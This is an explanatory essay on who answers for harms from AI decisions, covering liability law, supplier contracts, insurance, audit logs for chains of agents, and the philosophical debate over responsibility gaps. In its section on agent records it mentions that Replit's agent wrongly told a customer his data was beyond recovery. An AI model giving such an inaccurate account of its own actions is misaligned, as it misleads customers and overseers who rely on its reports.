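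- Section 230, a federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what users post. Some courts have held that it doesn't protect a platform's own design choices, such as features that keep children scrolling.
- The First Amendment protects speech. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.
- Product liability makes manufacturers answer for foreseeable dangers in what they sell, and courts have begun applying it to software.
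- Agency law makes people answer for jobs they delegate or carry out for others, as in the Workday case.

Hilbert thinks these routes share the principle that responsibility follows the human decisions that shaped the system. Hilbert sorts those decisions into five layers: choosing what the model should optimise, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and monitoring its effects. For each layer, a court would ask whether the choice was attributable to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should bear.

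This works well when one decision explains the harm. Hilbert cites a US healthcare algorithm whose designers used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs, so they had to be sicker than white patients to get extra care. Nobody had to understand the model's internal workings to find that mistake.

The claim that courts are converging is weaker. The court in the Workday case only refused to dismiss the suit, but Hilbert writes that it held a company liable as a principal for its agent's actions. On Mobley's theory, moreover, Workday is the agent and the employers are the principals. The other three cases concern social media and a companion chatbot, so they have little bearing on loans or hiring. Hilbert also discloses having testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, which is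 a reason to read the paper's account of the cases critically.

A harder problem is establishing which choice was wrong, even after showing that people made every one. Hilbert's chain includes everyone at the bank who had a hand in the van owner's score. To decide between them, a court would have to ask what each could have foreseen and done differently, as in any negligence case. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying whom to question than for dividing the damages. Hilbert accepts that courts still lack a clear way to set each person's share, and that proving fault inside an opaque model remains difficult.

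### What opacity does to proof

Fault is easy to prove when a firm has written an explicit rule. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant got an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. If a learned model instead marks down older applicants based on dozens of small clues, such as old job titles, changing only the date of birth might not change the result.

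Even when everyone agrees that a model is faulty, a victim may be unable to show that the fault affected her. Suppose a sound model would refuse loans to 100 traders with seasonal incomes, and a bank's faulty model refuses the same 100 and another 80. If nothing distinguishes the extra 80 from the rest, the chance that the fault caused any one refusal is 80 ÷ 180, or 44%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the fault more likely than not caused her refusal, so all 180 could lose, even though a sound model would have approved 80 of them.

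If the faulty model had refused 110 extra traders instead of 80, the chance that the fault caused any given refusal would be 110 ÷ 210, or 52%. All 210 could then win, including the 100 whom a sound model would also have refused. The result changes once the fault more than doubles the number of refusals.

A court could avoid both outcomes by awarding each trader a share of the loss equal to the probability that the bank caused it. With 180 refusals, each trader would get 44% of a full award. The bank would pay for 80 losses in total, but the 80 traders it had harmed would receive less than half of what they lost.

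Good records would allow a better answer. The bank could build a corrected model, run all 180 applications through it, and see which 80 it accepts. Nobody would need to explain the original network, but the two sides would have to agree on the correction, and they would probably argue about it.

### Disclosure, presumptions and strict liability

The mildest proposed remedy is a court order to disclose the records. It deals with secrecy, but it can't produce records that nobody kept. The Workday case shows that disclosure can also be limited when records are legally privileged or data is held by customers.

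A presumption of defect goes further. Under Hilbert's version, if a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court presumes that it is defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the records and gives it a reason to keep them. A careful company might still lose because it couldn't prove its care, so a presumption makes opaque models more expensive to use. That extra cost seems desirable where a readable model would do nearly as well.

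Strict liability removes the question of fault. In the earlier example of two rival firms, it would make each bear more of the harm from rushing, giving both a reason to wait. But victims would still have to prove causation, and a court would have to decide what counts as harm. A bank may lawfully refuse someone who would have repaid, as long as it doesn't discriminate or break another rule.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed disclosure orders and presumptions for AI in a directive on AI liability that it later abandoned. The EU's new Product Liability Directive includes both, as well as strict liability for defective software. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence when ordered to, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult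 and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But people can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would cover someone hurt by a faulty delivery robot but not the van owner, who lost a £12,000 loan and perhaps a season's work.

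## Who answers when the model belongs to a supplier?

The main suppliers' standard contracts usually let a bank recover very little of the compensation it has to pay a customer for a model's mistake. The bank therefore carries most of the risk of a model that it didn't build and can't inspect.

Suppose the van owner's bank rents a language model to replace its own network. The model reads applicants' bank statements and recommends whom to refuse. The supplier keeps the weights (the model's parameters), the training data and most of its test results. The bank can test the model from outside, but its contract probably forbids it to investigate how the model works inside. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban any attempt to "reverse engineer or duplicate" the service. OpenAI also bans reverse engineering, and Microsoft forbids customers to use its generative AI services to discover a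 model's underlying components. Suppliers have a fair reason for these bans, since a competitor could pose as a customer, but the bans also apply to honest banks.

Ten of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith". Three described the supplier or developer as the one accountable for the system, but suppliers do not write their contracts that way.

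### Models that change without notice

In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI promises to notify a customer of any update that "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Microsoft may make "commercially reasonable changes" to its online services, and neither company has to ask customers for permission first.

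An update can improve a model on average and still harm some people. Suppose the bank's rented model wrongly turns down 800 of 10,000 good applicants a year, including 100 of the 500 who have seasonal incomes. After an update it wrongly turns down only 700, but 200 of them have seasonal incomes, so the van owner's chance of a wrongful refusal has doubled from 20% to 40%. The supplier can truthfully call this an improvement, and it has no reason to think it must notify anyone.

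A bank that tests each new version of a supplier's model on 300 stored applications could easily miss a doubling of wrongful refusals among applicants with seasonal incomes. If the 300 are typical good applicants, only 15 have seasonal incomes, and the bank would expect wrongful refusals among them to rise from three to six. If it deliberately stored applications from 100 such applicants, it would expect a rise from 20 to 40, which is hard to overlook.

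Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which prevents unexpected changes until the supplier retires that version. After that, the bank can no longer rerun the van owner's application on the model it used to refuse her, however good its records are.

Suppliers also change their contracts. Google Cloud logged 11 updates to its service-specific terms between January and July 2026, some of them about AI agents. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, noticed that Microsoft had deleted a paragraph on copyright protection for one AI product without listing the change, although the protection itself remained. Microsoft generally keeps the same terms for the length of a subscription, while Anthropic's new terms can take effect 30 days after it posts them.

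### What suppliers promise

The main terms of two large suppliers differ less than their models do:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty (a promise about quality) | None on accuracy | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the past 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Indemnity (a promise to pay for other people's claims) | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
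| Audit | No right to inspect the model | A copy of a security audit, at most once a year |
| Incidents | Customer must report a compromised account | Customer must report unauthorised access |

Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether a person should review the output. As far as the law allows, its terms limit what the bank could recover to the fees it paid over the past year, say £200,000, even for a loss that Anthropic foresaw and negligently caused. The bank couldn't recover lost profits at all. Some caps are far lower, such as the $1,000 limit on OpenAI's total liability to merchants in its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*.

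The security audit would help the bank judge whether its data is safe, but it wouldn't show how the model treats market traders. Neither supplier promises in its main terms to warn customers when it discovers that a model makes a particular kind of mistake. A large bank may be able to negotiate for such a warning, but a small lender that signs up online can't.

### What the indemnities cover

The big suppliers protect customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. This makes sense because the supplier chose the training data and customers can't check it. But the protection has many exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose it if they ignore safety features or use output they should have known was infringing. The protection also excludes trademark claims and test versions of products. Google covers only paid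 use, according to a copy of its terms in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes the protection conditional. Customers who can configure the safety systems themselves must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their product for copied material, and keep the results to show Microsoft if someone sues. A supplier could offer similar terms for discrimination claims and defend a bank that had tested for bias on its own applicants. None of the indemnities above covers discrimination claims, so if the van owner sued her bank for discrimination, it would have to defend itself without its supplier's help.

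Customers indemnify suppliers. If a bank built its lending software on OpenAI's model and a loan applicant sued OpenAI instead of the bank, on a theory like the one in the Workday case, the bank would apparently have to cover OpenAI's costs and damages, with no cap. Microsoft goes further for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, requiring the customer to pay for resulting claims even if Microsoft was negligent.

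### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm.

Suppose a model misreads a common bank statement layout, and the supplier could fix it for £300,000, while 200 banks building their own workarounds would spend £10,000 each, or £2 million in total. The supplier should bear the resulting loss because it can prevent the error for less. But if a bank sets its cut-off for approving loans badly, only the bank can prevent the harm cheaply, and the supplier may not know that its model is used on loan applications.

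Liability caps ignore this distinction. Suppose that, without special testing on loan applications, the model has a 10% chance of developing a fault that costs £5 million in compensation. Testing would cost the supplier £150,000 and cut the chance to 2%. The supplier's expected payments are:

| | No cap | Cap of £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier doesn't test** | £500,000 | £20,000 |
| **Supplier tests** | £100,000 | £4,000 |

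Without a cap, testing saves the supplier £400,000, so it tests. The cap reduces that saving to £16,000, so the supplier doesn't test, even though the total benefit to everyone would be well above the cost. If the same test protected ten such customers, it would save the supplier £160,000, just enough to cover the cost. Caps therefore discourage testing for unusual uses the most and general testing the least. Concern for its reputation also gives a supplier a reason to test, if customers can trace a fault to it.

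The bank bears the other £4.8 million, so it would gladly pay the supplier £150,000 to run the test. But it can't tell whether the supplier ran it. A supplier that took the money and skipped the test would get away with it nine times out of ten.

The bank could run its own check instead. Suppose this costs £100,000 and catches half of all faults before they do harm. The check saves the bank £240,000 on average if the supplier hasn't tested the model, but only £48,000 if it has, so it is worth running only in the first case. A bank that is 80% sure the supplier has tested expects to save about £86,000, less than the check costs, so it skips the check. If its confidence came from a sales presentation, and the supplier had already decided not to test because of the cap, nobody has checked the model. A bank that worked through the supplier's incentives would be more suspicious and would run the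 check.

There is a good case for capping the supplier's liability. A supplier may charge the same price to a customer who drafts party invitations and a bank that sorts loan applications, and only the customer knows what is at stake. If the supplier covered every loss, it would charge the first customer for the bank's risks, and the bank would have little reason to check anything. In this example, though, a cap of about £1.9 million would be enough to make testing worthwhile for the supplier. That is a little over nine times the annual fee, whereas the standard terms set the cap at one year's fee. The bank would still bear more than half of the loss, so it would still have a reason to be careful.

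### When a supplier can't pay

Removing the liability cap doesn't help if the supplier can't pay the damages. A start-up with £500,000 in assets and unlimited liability can't lose more than £500,000, so testing saves it only £40,000 in expected payments. It will behave like a rich company with a £500,000 cap, and its victims will go largely unpaid. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". The Federal Trade Commission faced the same problem in its case against Air AI, whose operators couldn't afford most of the judgment.

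Even a very large supplier may be unable to cover the losses if a fault affects enough customers. A fault that cost each of 2,000 customers £5 million would cost £10 billion in total.

One remedy is to hold the deployer fully liable to the victim. An established bank can usually pay, and it would have a reason to choose suppliers that can reimburse it. This fails when the deployer is also a start-up. A law could also require suppliers to hold insurance, which would get victims paid. But insurance makes suppliers more careful only if insurers can tell which ones are careful and charge them less. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that insurers without independent access to models could end up charging everyone more to allow for uncertainty, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

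### What insurers will cover

Some insurers are choosing not to cover AI at all. In the US, the basic business policy, commercial general liability insurance, covers injuries, damaged property and some other harms such as defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers have been able to add since January 2026. One excludes all of these harms, another excludes only the category that includes defamation, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work.

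The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that a credit score is a response, though the form's examples are text, images, audio, video and code. US courts usually read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

General liability insurance wouldn't normally pay for a wrongly refused loan, because the loss is purely financial. A bank would claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, and its directors would claim on their own liability policy. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for both types of policy. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a firm's internal rules on AI and to its failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. A company that relied on a consultant's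 report containing AI-invented references might therefore be uninsured even if it hadn't used AI itself.

It isn't clear how many policies contain AI exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the standard ones at the insurance data company Verisk, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which may mean they cover it by default. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).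 As of July, no leading court case had tested the exclusions.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a business at all. But competition gives insurers a reason to cover AI, since almost every business now uses it and many will prefer a policy that includes it.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) lists three products. Munich Re guarantees a model's performance. Armilla requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, which would give the bank some of the outside scrutiny that its supplier's contract lacks. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits against firms that use generative AI. Insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming at the same time, and Risk & Insurance also reports Gallagher Re's concern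 that a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

There is still little public evidence on what insurers have paid out. Snape reported in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that seven of 13 surveyed insurers that cover lawyers had seen AI-related claims rise over the past year. The sample is small, and lawyers are unusual in how often their mistakes appear in court filings.

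### Where the 978% figure comes from

Articles on this subject often say that US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. American Banker repeats the figure without giving the number of lawsuits, and Intelligent Insurer's headline, *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026), gets the starting year wrong. The figure comes from Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re report of March 2026 written in association with MIT and Testudo. The data seem to be Testudo's, since Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* attributes another of the report's growth rates to Testudo. The Royal Gazette pointed out that Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits.

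News coverage of the report gives a total of just over 700 lawsuits from 2020 to 2025, with growth of 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If there were 32 lawsuits in 2021, a rise of 978% would mean about 345 in 2025. The growth rates then imply about 146 in 2024 and 92 in 2023. Those four years add up to 615, which leaves a plausible 85 or so for 2020 and 2022 together.

The rise is real, but it starts from a very small base. Few firms used generative AI in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Testudo probably also counted lawsuits over other kinds of AI. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) used a narrower count and found 7 federal cases in 2022, 22 in 2024 and 94 in 2025.

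Neither count is much use for judging the risk to a bank that rents a model. Patent and copyright claims were the two largest categories in Gallagher Re's report, at 11.9% and 11.2% of cases. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 cases in the narrower count, so many of these lawsuits target suppliers. Both counts also cover only the number of lawsuits filed and leave out how much was paid.

### When agents from several suppliers work together

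Suppose the bank now divides its lending process among three agents from different suppliers. The first reads the van owner's bank statements and records her yearly income as £19,000 instead of the £31,000 she earns, because it treats three winter months as typical. The second uses the £19,000 to give her a score of 540. The third sends the refusal.

Each supplier can argue that it is not at fault. The first can point to a term that requires customers to check the output before they use it. The second can say that its model worked properly on the figure it received, and the third that its agent sent the letter it was told to send. The bank connected the agents without checking what passed between them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, make customers responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf and require them to provide suitable oversight. Anthropic takes no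 responsibility for third-party features, and both companies' indemnities exclude claims that arise from combining their output with other companies' products, as a chain of agents does.

Errors also build up. If three agents are each right 98% of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes, all three are right only about 94% of the time. American Banker cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. How far a fault spreads depends on how a firm connects its agents, so that figure isn't a forecast for any particular bank.

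To find out what happened to the van owner, the bank needs a record of every handover:

| What the bank records | What it can then find out |
|---|---|
| Each agent's exact input and output, under one case number | Where the wrong income first appeared |
| Each model's version, settings and instructions | Whether something had recently changed |
| Every file an agent opened and every action it took | Which agent altered a record or sent a letter |
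| Each agent's permissions, and who granted them | Who allowed the action |
| Every approval or correction by a person | Whether anyone saw the case in time |

With these records, the bank can correct her income figure and run the second agent again, several times if its scores vary. The cut-off is 580, so if she now scores about 610, the misreading caused the refusal. If she scores 560, the bank would have refused her anyway.

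Separate logins and limited permissions shorten the search for the agent that made an error. If all three agents share one login, the log may show that a record changed but not which agent changed it, so each agent needs its own login. Each should also have only the access its job requires. If the first agent can't send letters, investigators can rule it out when a wrong letter goes out. An agent that passes work to another shouldn't be able to pass on more access than it has itself.

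Separate software should keep the log, and the agents should have no way to edit it. An agent's own account isn't reliable. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told a customer that his data was beyond recovery. The bank should also store the log itself, because a supplier may not keep its part for long. OpenAI generally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the customer leaving, and the van owner may not complain until after that.

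## Can a decision be nobody's fault?

Complete records can show where a mistake began without showing that any person did wrong. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a model that looks for staff who steal by faking refunds. Outside testers have tried it on thousands of past cases. Of every 100 people it flags as thieves, about one is innocent, while the chain's own investigators used to get four in 100 wrong. The chain reinvestigates a random sample of cases every month, and the error rate holds steady.

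The model then flags a cashier with nine years' service. A manager hears her side, but under the chain's rules the model's finding stands unless she produces evidence against it. She can't, so she loses her job. Five months later, staff clearing out a storeroom find the goods her customers had returned, proving her refunds were genuine. Other cashiers' returns were in the same room, yet the model had cleared those cashiers. The supplier, the testers and the chain all rerun her case, and none of them can find out why the model flagged her and not the others.

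### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be nobody we can fairly blame for a harm like this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the user through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. If the machine works as the manual describes, the user is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the maker is.
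3. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and it may change them while in use. Neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm for which nobody is fairly responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have foreseen or prevented this particular wait. Having a person check the machine doesn't always help. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist is useful because nobody there can check it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks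 unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

The third step fits the cashier's case only partly. The model may not have changed since the testers examined it. Although nobody could have predicted its error about her, everyone could predict that it would sometimes be wrong. If the chain dismisses 300 people a year on the model's findings, it should expect about three of them to be innocent. Matthias sets this kind of knowledge aside in a footnote, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That reason seems inadequate, since we blame drunk drivers without asking whether they could have predicted which pedestrian they would hit.

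### Was it wrong to use the model?

Many critics of Matthias look for the fault in the decision to use an unpredictable machine. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give the example of a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. If it kills someone, the manager can be to blame. Hilbert compares a model's developer to someone who makes dice. The maker doesn't choose how any throw lands, but does choose how the dice are weighted, and is responsible for that choice. Hilbert thinks the link between human choices and a model's output would break only if a machine replaced its goals with ones that came from no person.

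The chain's head of HR chose the dice in the cashier's case, but the alternative was to keep using investigators, who would have wrongly dismissed about 12 people a year instead of three. It would be odd to blame someone for choosing the safer method when every method makes some mistakes. The argument does show that the head of HR must justify the choice, and the error rates largely justify it.

They may not go far enough, because the model is opaque. An investigator could have told the cashier what looked suspicious, and she could have replied. The chain instead asked her to disprove a charge whose grounds nobody could state. If that is unfair whatever the error rate, the head of HR was at fault for adopting the rule, and there is no gap in responsibility. The objection is strong, especially since the chain could have used the model only to decide whom to investigate. But under the old system,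 nine more innocent people would lose their jobs each year. Anyone who thinks that difference made the rule reasonable still has to say who is at fault for dismissing the cashier.

Others deny the gap on more general grounds. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technology. Kiener (2024) thinks the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible, because so many contribute to what an AI system does. The cashier could question the supplier, the testers, the head of HR and the manager who heard her case. But this is the problem of many hands again, and she might find that each of them acted reasonably.

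### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. Königs argues that a machine's autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice, so gaps can arise only where everyone took proper care. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify its risks is to blame if it hurts someone, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Königs therefore rejects the usual worry that gaps will make people less careful, because careless people still risk blame, damages and punishment.

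This is mostly convincing in the cashier's case. The threat of blame could at best have made the head of HR do what they did anyway. But the threat deters carelessness only if outsiders can tell a careful firm from a careless one. Suppose a rival chain bought a similar model, skipped the tests and also dismissed an innocent cashier. Both chains say that nobody can explain what the model did. If a court can't tell them apart, the careless chain escapes blame by using the same excuse as the careful one. A legal presumption of defect would help, since only the careful chain has test results to show.

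In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne (2025) replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. Königs had anticipated this, and says in a footnote that on such a definition he would deny that responsibility gaps exist. Champagne also argues that it is pointless to ask engineers to foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, but means a machine with something like free will, and accepts that nobody has built one yet. The testers could measure how often the refund model was wrong, and the chain could have declined to use it.

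Königs's view also leaves room for a complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable. In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. They think society can accept this if the risk is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then decide how much risk is reasonable. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent. At the supermarket, the chain and its supplier decided that one wrongful dismissal in 100 was good enough, and the cashiers had no say.

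### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that philosophers have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can go missing for its own reasons. Applied to the cashier, they come out like this:

| Kind of responsibility | In the cashier's case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability, or deserving blame | Absent if everyone took proper care | Good records, so that careless people can't hide |
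| Moral accountability, or explaining oneself to other people | The manager can't tell her why the model flagged her | A readable model, or reasons that a person has checked |
| Public accountability, or officials explaining themselves to the public | Would matter if she worked for a city council | Contracts that let officials disclose how the model works |
| Active responsibility, or recognising and meeting a duty to prevent harm | Absent if the head of HR thinks only about theft | Training, time and authority to look for harm |

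Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If the model were readable, the cashier might learn why it flagged her, but that wouldn't make anyone responsible for preventing the next mistake. A compensation scheme could pay her without giving anyone a reason to search the storeroom.

The remedy Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose, "meaningful human control", has two conditions. The whole system, including the people in it, should respond to the reasons that matter. At least one person should also understand the system's limits and accept that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. The chain can meet the second condition by choosing and training someone. Because the model is usually right, the chain can show that it meets the first condition on average, but nobody can show that the model responded to the right reasons in the cashier's case.

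### What the chain owes the cashier

The chain can owe the cashier substantial compensation even if nobody there deserves blame. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Königs separates blame from the duty to compensate, as the law often does.

The cashier should get her job back, a corrected record and her lost wages, which come to £10,000 if she earned £2,000 a month. The chain benefits from the model and knew that it would dismiss about three innocent people a year, so it could have set money aside for them. Some compensation schemes already pay without settling who was at fault. The US, for example, taxes each vaccine dose to fund compensation for injuries. About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury, according to Hilbert.

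However, paying only the people who can prove their innocence isn't enough. The cashier was lucky that someone cleared out the storeroom. If the chain expects to wrong three people a year and compensates only one, it should keep looking for the other two.

The chain should also give her an answer. It can tell her how it tested the model, how many mistakes it expected, why it thought that number was acceptable, and what it has done since to find out why the model flagged her. Admitting that it still doesn't know why is disappointing, but better than giving her a reason that an explanation tool produced and nobody can verify.

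A person can apologise without admitting fault. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, recalls the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. Most of us would think badly of a driver who felt no need to say anything to the parents. Kiener argues that people who have suffered harm want someone to *owe* them an explanation, since otherwise their injury is treated as mere bad luck and left to an insurer.

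The chain now knows that returned goods can sit in a storeroom for months, so it also owes its other cashiers a search of the storerooms before it dismisses anyone else. If it doesn't search and another innocent cashier loses her job for the same reason, somebody will be to blame.

### Could a gap be welcome?

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are good for us. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which important moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. Making such a choice can weigh on a person for years. Handing it to a machine could lift some of that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

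Danaher's argument doesn't fit the cashier's case, because the model had to settle a question of fact, whether she stole the money, rather than make a tragic choice. The argument fits better if the chain has to cut ten jobs from a store with 100 equally good cashiers. A model could spare the store manager from choosing among colleagues, but so could a lottery, and everyone would understand how the lottery worked. With an opaque model, people who lose their jobs may suspect that they were picked for a reason, perhaps a bad one.

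Somebody at the chain still decided to cut ten jobs and let a machine choose who would lose them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, similarly argues that a commander who lets machines decide whom to kill may be abdicating responsibility, but that one who refuses to use AI that would spare civilians isn't innocent either. Delegation might therefore ease the store manager's conscience, but it shouldn't ease that of the executive who ordered the cuts.

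### Accepting blame in advance

If nobody is at fault, perhaps someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, an arrangement they call a "blank check". Accepting it would be a condition of the post, and in return the commander would get the prestige of office and perhaps credit for anything the machines did well. A commander who expected to take the punishment would examine the weapons carefully before using them. If nobody was willing to accept these terms, the army shouldn't use the weapons.

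Suppose the chain's head of HR signed such an agreement for the refund model. With 300 dismissals a year and a 1% chance that each is wrong, the chance of at least one wrongful dismissal is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If every mistake came to light, the head of HR would almost certainly face punishment within a year, even though the model wrongs fewer people than the old system did. Most executives would refuse or demand a lot of money, and the chain would then be paying someone to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens require the person's free and informed consent, but a manager who must sign to keep a job hardly consents freely. They accept that whoever forced the signature should bear the responsibility.

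Kiener makes a more basic objection, that people can't come to deserve blame by agreeing to it, any more than they can come to deserve hatred by asking for it. Whether blame is appropriate depends on whether the head of HR was careless, not on whether they agreed to be blamed.

The proposal might be defensible as a form of strict liability. But Kiener notes that strict criminal liability is normally reserved for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas the proposal covers war crimes. Consent doesn't solve this. If every commander has to sign, they have little control over what they will be punished for, and if signing is optional, the gap remains whenever a commander declines.

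Kiener thinks people can instead take on a duty to answer for the harm by explaining it, apologising, following up with the victim and trying to prevent a repeat. They can do so even after the harm has happened, if they had some part in developing or using the system. An apology from an executive at an unrelated company would mean nothing to the cashier and might insult her.

This is much fairer to the head of HR, because having to explain a reasonable decision isn't a punishment. But the cashier gets an answer only if somebody volunteers. The chain can fix that by making the duty part of the job. For this to be fair, the job must also come with the authority to stop the model and the time to look into complaints, or the head of HR will become a moral crumple zone.

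### Is the firm's responsibility enough?

Alternatively, the chain itself may bear the responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that a company can be a responsible agent in its own right, since it can have goals and act on them much as a person does. List thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or there is an arrangement to transfer liability for what they do.

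Treating the company as an agent is most useful when several people's small faults add up. Suppose a buyer at the chain rounded down the model's error rate, an analyst left the smallest stores out of the monthly checks, and a manager cut hearings from 30 minutes to 20. None of them would deserve much blame, but a company that let all this happen would have been careless. The cashier's case has no such faults. If the chain took every reasonable precaution, it has the same excuse as a person who did. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) notes that philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for collective agents as well as machines, so shifting responsibility from the model to the company may just create the same gap there.

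Punishing a company also influences people only indirectly. Champagne and Tonkens observe that a fine works only because it hurts people who have a stake in the company. Those people may be shareholders who had never heard of the refund model, while the head of HR may have moved to another job.

The company's responsibility is enough for the cashier's back pay and reinstatement. Her £10,000 is worth the same whether or not anyone was at fault, and only the company can give her the job back. But she also needs an explanation from a person who can answer her questions, not a letter from "the HR team". The company's responsibility also isn't enough to prevent more wrongful dismissals. If innocent cashiers keep losing their jobs and every inquiry clears every individual, the company has probably never given anyone the job of stopping the model. In that case, the executives who should have done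 so are at fault.
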